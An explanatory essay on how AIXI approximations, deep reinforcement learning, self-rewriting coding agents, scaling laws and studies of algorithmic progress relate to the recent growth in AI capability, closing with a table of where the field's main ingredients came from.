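For several years, direct approximations of AIXI remained tiny. Researchers ran a brute-force version on repeated games with two players and two moves each, such as the prisoner's dilemma. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first version to handle a range of tasks. Its five authors included Hutter and David Silver, who later led much of DeepMind's work on games. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps AIXI's division into a predictor and a planner but replaces both with versions that are practical to compute.

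The predictor is context tree weighting, a method from data compression. The agent's whole history of actions, observations and rewards becomes a string of bits, and the task is to predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A single model is a tree of questions about the past: was the last bit a 1, and if so, what was the bit before it? Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which counts how many zeros and ones have followed that particular context. If a leaf has seen a zeros and b ones, its forecast is

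$$P(\text{next bit is }1) = \frac{b+\tfrac{1}{2}}{a+b+1}$$

A new leaf therefore gives 1/2, and one that has seen three ones and no zeros gives 7/8.

Nobody knows in advance how far back the tree should look, so the method averages over all trees up to a chosen depth. A tree's prior weight is 2 to the minus the number of bits needed to describe its shape. This is Solomonoff's rule again, with trees in place of programs. The number of trees grows extremely fast: there are 458,330 of depth five or less, and about 210 billion of depth six or less. MC-AIXI-CTW used depths of up to 96. Context tree weighting nevertheless computes the average exactly, using a single large tree and one rule at each branching point:

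$$P_w = \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{stop}} + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{w}^{0}\,P_{w}^{1}$$

P_stop is the probability of the data, calculated from the counts at this point, if the tree uses no bits further back. The other term is the probability if the tree uses one more bit, and it is the product of the results from the two branches. Each new bit changes only the points along one path, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the depth instead of the number of trees.

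The planner replaces AIXI's search through all possible futures. The agent's version of Pacman had four actions and 2¹⁶ possible observations, so searching even four moves ahead would involve about 5 × 10²¹ branches. Veness and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had recently transformed computer Go. Starting from its actual history, the agent simulates a future by choosing an action, drawing an observation and reward at random from the predictor, and repeating. It favors actions that did well in earlier simulations or have been tried only a few times, then chooses at random once it reaches an unexplored position. When the simulation ends, the agent updates the average reward of each choice along the way. After several hundred or several thousand simulations, it takes the action with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, the averages would converge on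 the values that a full search gives.

The same program received eight small problems without their rules. The table gives the resources it needed to play nearly optimally and the average reward it then achieved.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells, with no clue to position | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
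| Maze with cheese, seeing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Two doors, a tiger behind one, unreliable sounds | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| The same, but the agent must stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid, with no clue to position | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
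| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

The rewards are on different scales, so they cannot be compared between rows. In noughts and crosses, a win earned a reward of 2 and took at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average was 1/18, or about 0.06. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems.

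The agent learned slowly. It needed half a million moves to master noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and five million rounds to master a poker game that people can learn in minutes. A much cruder planner, which averaged random futures without building a tree, did about as well on most of the problems. The exception was the tiger problem with the chair, where the agent has to listen while sitting and only then stand up. The crude planner's average reward there was −0.97. Veness and colleagues thought most of their problems were too simple to require planning several steps ahead.

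Pacman was the hardest test, with a 17-by-17 maze, four ghosts and about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it was still improving with more experience and search. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. The agent received 16 bits of information that the experimenters had chosen, rather than the image on the screen. The bits covered details such as whether there was a wall or a visible ghost in each direction and whether food was near enough to smell.

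Veness and colleagues acknowledged that if no tree of moderate size can predict an environment, the agent does badly or needs a prohibitive amount of experience. They thought it "unrealistic" to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Even a screen of the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, has 33,600 pixels in 128 colours, or seven bits per pixel. A context of 96 bits covers fewer than 14 of those pixels, so the ball would drop out of the predictor's context long before it reached the bat. Planning far enough ahead to recognise the value of exploring would also have taken too much computation, so the experimenters made the agent take random actions, very often at first and less often later.

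Expectations were nevertheless high. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported on a London talk in which Legg listed the games MC-AIXI could already play. At the time, it was learning checkers, and chess was to be next. Neither game appears among the problems in the December 2010 version of the paper.

### The arcade games

In 2012, Hutter predicted that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could feasibly learn hundreds of arcade games purely by trial and error. His forecast was unusually easy to check because he specified the method, the task and how the agent would learn.

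Researchers soon succeeded at the task. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented a DeepMind agent, called a deep Q-network, that learned seven Atari games from the screen. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, a fuller version published in *Nature* in 2015, covered 49 games.

Q(s, a) stands for the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. A neural network estimated this quantity. Its input was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey, and its output was one number for each position of the joystick and button. The agent usually took the action with the highest number and sometimes a random one. After each move, gradient descent adjusted the network so that its estimate came closer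 to

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is the discount, set at 0.99. If a move earns 1 point and the best estimate for the next screen is 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The network therefore learns from its own estimates for later screens, which can make training unstable. To counter this, DeepMind's researchers stored the last million moves and trained on random samples from them, so that successive examples were less alike. In the 2015 version they also computed the targets with an older copy of the network, which they updated only occasionally.

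The 2013 agent beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. The 2015 agent used the same design and settings for all 49 games, with about 38 days' worth of play on each. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. The researchers compared it with a professional games tester, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester 100%. It scored above 75% on 29 games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it scored about 1,300%. It scored 13% in Ms. Pac-Man and zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward comes after a long series of correct moves.

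Almost nothing in this design comes from AIXI. The network doesn't predict the next screen, so the agent has no model of its environment and cannot plan by simulating futures. It has no mixture of hypotheses and no preference for short programs. Q-learning dates from 1989, and networks of this type had been used to read handwritten digits since around the same time. Hutter was right that one algorithm could soon learn a wide range of arcade games by trial and error, though it failed at several, but he was wrong about which algorithm it would be. There appears to be no direct comparison with MC-AIXI-CTW on the 49 games, but MC-AIXI-CTW would almost certainly have done worse, because its predictor could process so little of a screen.

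Overlapping authorship complicates this story. Silver, who co-wrote the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, also co-wrote both Atari papers. Joel Veness, the lead author on MC-AIXI-CTW, co-wrote the one in *Nature*, as did Legg. Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, who co-wrote both, had been doctoral students in Schmidhuber's lab. Hutter co-wrote neither. Veness had also helped to build the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that turned Atari games into a standard test for general agents. The *Nature* paper cited Legg and Hutter's article on universal intelligence when it described competence across many tasks as a central goal of the field. The formal theory plausibly influenced what these researchers chose to measure, since scoring one agent on many games is a crude version of the universal intelligence measure, but it had much less influence on what they built.

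Parts of MC-AIXI-CTW reappeared in later systems. In 2016 a DeepMind team that included Marc Bellemare used a relative of context tree weighting to estimate how unfamiliar each screen was, and gave a deep Q-network extra reward for unfamiliar ones. With this bonus, the agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with two without it. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, combined a learned model of the game with Monte Carlo tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW had done, and mastered Go, chess and shogi as well as Atari. But its model was a neural network trained by gradient descent. This suggests that Veness and colleagues had a sound overall plan and that their predictor was the weak part, although the predictor tied their agent most closely to Solomonoff's theory.

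### Was the ideal worth approximating?

While engineers were moving away from AIXI, theorists were finding problems with the ideal itself. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend on the choice of reference machine and that its usual infinite-horizon form is not limit-computable. Both results matter for the hope of building agents by approximating the definition. If the ideal is arbitrary, a closer approximation is not necessarily a better agent.

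One of Leike and Hutter's constructions removes AIXI's preferences altogether. For an AIXI that lives for m cycles, they describe a universal machine on which every program begins with m extra bits. These bits determine which of the agent's actions the machine reverses before passing them on. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so every action leads to the same expected reward. The machine is plainly artificial, since its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has cycles.

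The machine that makes AIXI cling to a fixed routine is harder to dismiss, because it can run any program written for an ordinary machine with only a few extra bits. Ten extra bits are enough to make AIXI keep to the routine whenever it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward. Ten bits hardly matter for a pure predictor, since by Solomonoff's bound they add at most about 3.5 to the total squared error over all time. But their effect on an agent can be permanent, because the agent never takes the actions that would correct its belief. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable machine and a long enough horizon, AIXI sticks to a routine that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

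Nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural reference machine, which would be the obvious remedy. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another and proved that the ranking he wanted does not exist. Requiring the machine to be close to a standard one still leaves someone to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter reviewed the proposed senses in which AIXI might be optimal and concluded that none was both non-trivial and independent of the reference machine. A modified agent called BayesExp, which adds bouts of exploration, approaches the best possible average reward in every computable environment. It does so by taking actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and the guarantee would still hold if the agent fell into a trap where its actions no longer affected its reward.

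Veness and colleagues had already added forced exploration to MC-AIXI-CTW because in practice it could not plan far enough ahead. They had also avoided the problem of the reference machine by choosing a prior over trees that suited their tasks. Practical agents can therefore work despite these theorems, but only if their designers make decisions that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

The results on computability are milder than they sound. Leike and Hutter proved that no computer can run AIXI exactly, whatever the reference machine. If one could, an environment could run AIXI too, giving no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do and the maximum reward forever after it does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its current behavior. Its prior would still give some fixed weight to the environment that rewards a change, so AIXI would have to depart from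 its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Their stronger result, that AIXI is not even limit-computable, covers agents with an infinite horizon and particular reference machines. Their bounds leave the question open for an AIXI with a finite lifetime, the version Hutter had called limit-computable in 2012. The original formula also counts only futures that never end, so the agent oddly prefers a tiny reward followed by an eternity of nothing to a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents the corrected formula as the right way to maximise expected reward and as easier to compute. The limit-computable version of AIXI uses that formula, and its margin of error can shrink toward zero over time. An ordinary computer can therefore approach the ideal, but the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

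*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) questions whether approximation works even for the predictor. The two main problems with Solomonoff induction are that it depends on a choice of machine and that it is uncomputable. Defenders usually reply that the choice is harmless because predictors built on different machines come to agree as data accumulate, and that uncomputability is harmless because computable approximations exist. The article argues that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always come to agree. Someone who builds a real system therefore can't rely on that agreement to dismiss the choice of machine. The evidence for a practical predictor has to come from its performance, though the objection doesn't show that any particular approximation predicts badly.

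### A Gödel machine without proofs

The Gödel machine was also impractical. Finding a proof that a rewrite will help is far beyond current methods for any program of interesting size, partly because nobody can write down axioms for the world in which the program will run. Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that its overhead, like that of Hutter's universal solver, is too large for everyday problems.

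In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proofs. Their program is a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running software. It can also edit its own code, which is ordinary software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent examines a record of its failures and rewrites part of its code. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems and, if it still works, joins the archive with its score. Weaker versions stay available because a change that lowers the score now may lead to a better design later.

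After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. Typical improvements were better file-editing tools and generating several solutions, then choosing among them. Versions of the system without the archive, or without the ability to improve the agent doing the rewriting, made less progress.

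The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles Schmidhuber's Gödel machine less than its name suggests. Unlike Schmidhuber, Zhang and colleagues did not let the system rewrite its language model or the rules for managing the archive, and they used test scores to identify improvements. Most of the system's competence came from the pretrained language model. The experiment supports Schmidhuber's older intuition that a program can usefully rewrite itself, but not his preference for proofs, since the system began to work only once its designers gave them up.

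Schmidhuber has since worked on the version without proofs, as a co-author of *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025). The agents with the best scores do not always have the best descendants, so the system decides which agent to develop next by estimating how well each agent's whole line of descendants will do. Under certain assumptions, a perfect estimate would let it make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In tests, the system produced better coding agents than earlier self-improving systems and used less computing time. The theory helped to improve a working system, though it specified only the rule for choosing which agent to develop.

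### Later agents derived from AIXI

A small group has continued to approximate AIXI directly. In 2022 Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng, a co-author of the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, built an agent that makes predictions from answers to logical questions about its history instead of from the most recent bits, an extension Veness and colleagues had suggested. A tree can then branch on whether infections have risen over the past week, for example, which no fixed number of recent bits would reveal. They tested the agent on simulated epidemics, in which it had to decide when to impose measures such as quarantine on a network of people.

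The agent still needed a source for its questions, and if none of an agent's models is good, collecting more data cannot fix that. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter responded in 2023 with DynamicHedgeAIXI, which accepts new models from a human operator while it runs and shifts weight toward those that predict well. They described it as the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far, and again tested it on epidemic control. Hutter had wanted an agent that starts with no knowledge and finds its own models, so relying on an operator is a considerable retreat.

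Another proposal from 2023, Self-AIXI, changes the planner. The agent predicts what it will do later and picks the best next action given that prediction, instead of searching through future actions. Its designers, most of whom worked at DeepMind, included Hutter and Veness. They proved that under suitable conditions the agent's performance converges to that of AIXI. They presented it partly as a way to bring the theory closer to modern reinforcement learning, where agents typically learn to predict good actions and do little explicit search. Related work similarly changes the predictor by training neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction.

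## What drove the gains in capability?

While Veness and colleagues were refining MC-AIXI-CTW, other groups were training neural networks on graphics cards made for video games. The result that convinced most of the field came from a yearly contest run by the organisers of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, now called AlexNet, that was wrong on all five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures. The next best entry failed on 26.2%.

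AlexNet was similar in design to the networks that read handwritten digits in 1989, but larger. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million pictures, and two graphics cards trained it in less than a week. Each layer requires many multiplications that don't depend on one another, and a graphics card can do hundreds at once.

Schmidhuber's own institute, IDSIA, had a similar success a year earlier, in 2011. Dan Cireșan and colleagues there trained networks of this type on graphics cards, and their system misread fewer traffic signs than people did. IDSIA, where Hutter developed AIXI, therefore also helped start the deep learning boom, though Cireșan's networks did not draw on AIXI.

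Techniques improved as models grew. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit reader at its original size and cut its error rate by 60% using modern training methods. The paper also cites a finding that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the training compute.

### The transformer

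Recurrent networks such as long short-term memory (LSTM) networks must process a text one word at a time, so much of a graphics processor sits idle during training.

In 2017 a team mostly at Google published the transformer, which drops recurrence and relies on a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of that word and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. In "the bridge collapsed because it was old", a trained network can give "bridge" a large weight when processing "it". During training, the network processes all the words of a passage at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length.

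Ho and colleagues estimated that a transformer needs about a seventh as much compute as earlier designs to reach the same loss. The 95% interval is wide, from about a third to a forty-sixth.

### Scaling laws

Larger networks cost more, so developers wanted to know in advance how much they would gain. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and compute grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 models, which people now call the Chinchilla scaling law:

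$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the log loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the added loss from having a finite network, and the third is the added loss from having finite data. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. These values use natural logarithms, so multiplying a loss by 1.44 converts it to bits.

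Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. DeepMind used about as much compute as it had for its earlier model, Gopher, to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, on much more text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Network penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
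| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

According to DeepMind's formula for predicting a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size but trained on more text, had a lower predicted loss and also did better in DeepMind's tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later refitted the formula and got noticeably different constants. With those constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower than Gopher's, but the gap is about half as large.

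Gopher's balance of network size and training data followed the advice of the time. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network, while Hoffmann's team later recommended growing the network and the data equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons later researchers found for the Kaplan team's mistake: the team used small test models, left some parameters out of the count, and used the same warm-up period for every training run. Researchers found and corrected the error by measurement, without a theory of what the right balance should be.

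The formula also implies that halving both penalties takes about 90 times the compute, because halving the network penalty takes about 8 times as many parameters and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as much text. Companies have paid for much larger increases. AlexNet's training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* the largest runs have now likely passed 10²⁶, some 200 million times as many. The report puts recent growth in training compute at about five times a year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about four times a year over the past decade.

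### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning model". OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This training works best on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each attempt gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average, so the successes get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the words of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to copy. If all eight attempts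 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so pretraining has to make it good enough to succeed occasionally.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can add a lot of capability. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. For comparison, the best score that Epoch AI recorded on its capabilities index rose by only about 11 points in the eleven months after o3's release.

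Model loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and its GPT-5.2 in late 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

It is harder to say which part of the new method was responsible for the gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. But developers were also doing more reinforcement learning in general and letting models use more compute per answer. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because developers had not trained models for those conditions.

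### Compute or better algorithms?

A new model may beat an old one because its developers used more compute, or because better algorithms and data got more out of the same compute. Developers usually change all three at once, so the causes are hard to separate.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of scale and better algorithms statistically, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had results on standard texts. They modified the Chinchilla formula so that the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens grew by a fixed percentage each year, to represent better algorithms. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the compute actually used grew about a million-fold. They then averaged each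 factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5–40%.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that nothing in the data directly showed a gain of 22,000. Parker Whitfill later raised a more serious problem. The study's method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, when in fact some are well ahead. If those developers also have more compute, it is easy to confuse the effect of better algorithms with the effect of more compute. Anson Ho, the study's first author, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

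Gundlach and colleagues instead took a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes since the LSTM together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, far less than 22,000 and well below 21.7, the product of the separate gains.

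They found most of the missing efficiency by training transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio account for 88% of the total.

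These totals depend heavily on extrapolation. The largest LSTM tested had about 20 million parameters, and the totals assume the trend holds over roughly five more orders of magnitude of compute. An abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the 2026 ICML conference summarises another version of the study, which gave 6,930 instead of 3,360. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure than either total, because it appeared within the range tested.

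If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline it's measured against. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger transformers with the same design. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an older type of transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts companies' own estimates very little, because they probably measure progress every few months.

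Newer studies extend the comparison to abilities other than predicting text. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Tenfold more compute would typically raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as 7.5 times more compute, while the compute used for the best model rose about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Better methods mattered much more for small models, with the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score falling 50-fold. The best model in the data was GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

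Better data may explain much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained the combinations. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Recent datasets draw on the whole Web and use filters that can predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. They also think design work mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Studies that compare efficiency at a fixed amount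 of compute don't measure that contribution.

Anson Ho found published estimates of the annual rate of improvement ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and guessed about 10-fold himself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and it includes training after pretraining. Matching an existing model is easier than surpassing the best one, partly because developers can train on a stronger model's outputs. Falling prices are also a poor guide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the price of a fixed capability fell 9- to 900-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and developers trained small models more heavily.

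The evidence suggests that compute was the larger cause of progress at the frontier until about 2024. The main dispute is over how much credit the transformer deserves, which became much more valuable because developers trained it with more compute.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI released unusually direct evidence in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of its models after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI had measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven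 times as fast. Perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year.

Under the scaling law, each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the last, so we would normally expect progress to slow. But the ratio of seven depends as much on the years of little progress as on the years of rapid progress. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong comment, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. On this account, the model it finished around March 2026 caught up with what had already been possible by combining two years of ordinary research with computing capacity OpenAI had not yet used.

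The published data don't establish what drove the gains. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka wanted to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The sample consists of code, so adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without an equal improvement in other areas. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and noted that loss doesn't capture any gains from reinforcement learning.

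AI systems may themselves be causing some of the speed-up, because they now do part of the research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa inferred, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. These figures measure programming, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the share of research ideas or decisions that come from AI.

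METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and thought AI's help with research was probably the main reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, just after the company introduced reasoning models and when coding agents were still too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's speed-up looks similar and came a year later, so reasoning models may have caused it too. METR's estimate carries more weight because it had access to internal data, but the public trend fits both explanations.

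### Where the ingredients came from

Some of these ingredients come from mathematics, but that alone doesn't support the theory-first view, because calculus and probability are not accounts of what intelligence is. The table separates formal models of intelligence from narrower mathematics and from trial and error.

| Ingredient | Origin | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | Video games | Engineering outside AI |
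| Gradient descent and backpropagation | Nineteenth-century optimisation and the chain rule of calculus | Narrower mathematics |
| Networks for images | Experiments on the visual cortex of cats, then Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 network | Neuroscience, then trial and error |
| Predicting the next word | Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 | Narrower mathematics |
| Attention | A 2014 remedy for poor machine translation of long sentences | Trial and error |
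| Filtered Web text | Training models on different selections and comparing them | Trial and error |
| Scaling laws | Curves fitted to the results of many training runs | Measurement |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Ronald Williams's 1992 formula for improving a random policy | Narrower mathematics |

The LSTM, which came from Schmidhuber's own group, is a good example of progress through narrower mathematics. In 1991 his student Sepp Hochreiter analysed why recurrent networks forget. To learn from an event 100 steps back, the training program multiplies the error signal by a factor at each step. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal survives. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed a memory cell in which the factor stays at 1. They derived it from a diagnosis of one fault in one kind of network, without using Solomonoff induction.

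Temporal-difference learning has a stronger theoretical basis. Richard Sutton, who later wrote "The Bitter Lesson", set it out in 1988 as a way to learn predictions before the final outcome is known. The program keeps an estimate V of the future reward from each situation s, and corrects it after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

As in the formula for deep Q-networks, r is the reward, s′ the next situation and γ the discount. The new term, η, sets the size of the correction. Suppose a position seems worth 10, the next move earns 1, and the new position seems worth 12. With no discount, the move and the new position are worth 13 together, so the first estimate was 3 too low. If η is 0.1, it rises to 10.3. Sutton drew on studies of animal learning, on a checkers program from the 1950s, and on Richard Bellman's mathematics of planning, which also underlies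 AIXI's alternating maxima and sums. Deep Q-networks use a version of this rule. In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that this version finds the right values if it stores a separate number for every situation and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and later work showed that the estimates can grow without limit when a network produces them, so DeepMind's engineers had to find ways to keep training stable.

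In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues based diffusion models, which now generate most AI images, on the thermodynamics of systems that drift toward disorder. The training program adds random noise to a picture until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to remove it one step at a time. Starting from pure noise, the trained network can then produce a new picture. When each step adds only a little noise, the reverse step has a known mathematical form, so the network has a well-defined task. The method became competitive in 2020, when Jonathan Ho and colleagues simplified it by dropping the weights that the theory assigned to different noise levels. This produced better pictures but a worse score on the theory's own measure.

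Theory also saves developers money when they choose settings for a large network. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out why by studying networks whose layers grow infinitely wide. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. If every parameter moves by the same amount in a helpful direction, doubling the number of inputs doubles the change in the total. For the usual training method, the learning rate in such a layer should therefore halve when the number of inputs doubles. Using this and similar rules, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a network of 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger network outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model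 of the same size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the training run.

In other cases, the theory was wrong or missing and the method worked anyway. In 2014, Adam, now the standard variant of gradient descent for language models, was published with a proof that it would converge. In 2018 other researchers found an error in the proof and constructed a simple problem on which Adam fails, but developers kept using Adam because it trained large networks well. In 2020 Noam Shazeer tested several small changes to the transformer, one of which is now standard. He attributed their success to "divine benevolence" and offered no other explanation.

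The studies of algorithmic progress can't show how much theory contributed overall, because they compare neural language models with one another. All of those models rely on backpropagation and on Shannon's measure of surprise, so the comparisons can't measure what either contributed. The ingredients whose value researchers have measured, such as the transformer and filtered data, came largely from trial and error.

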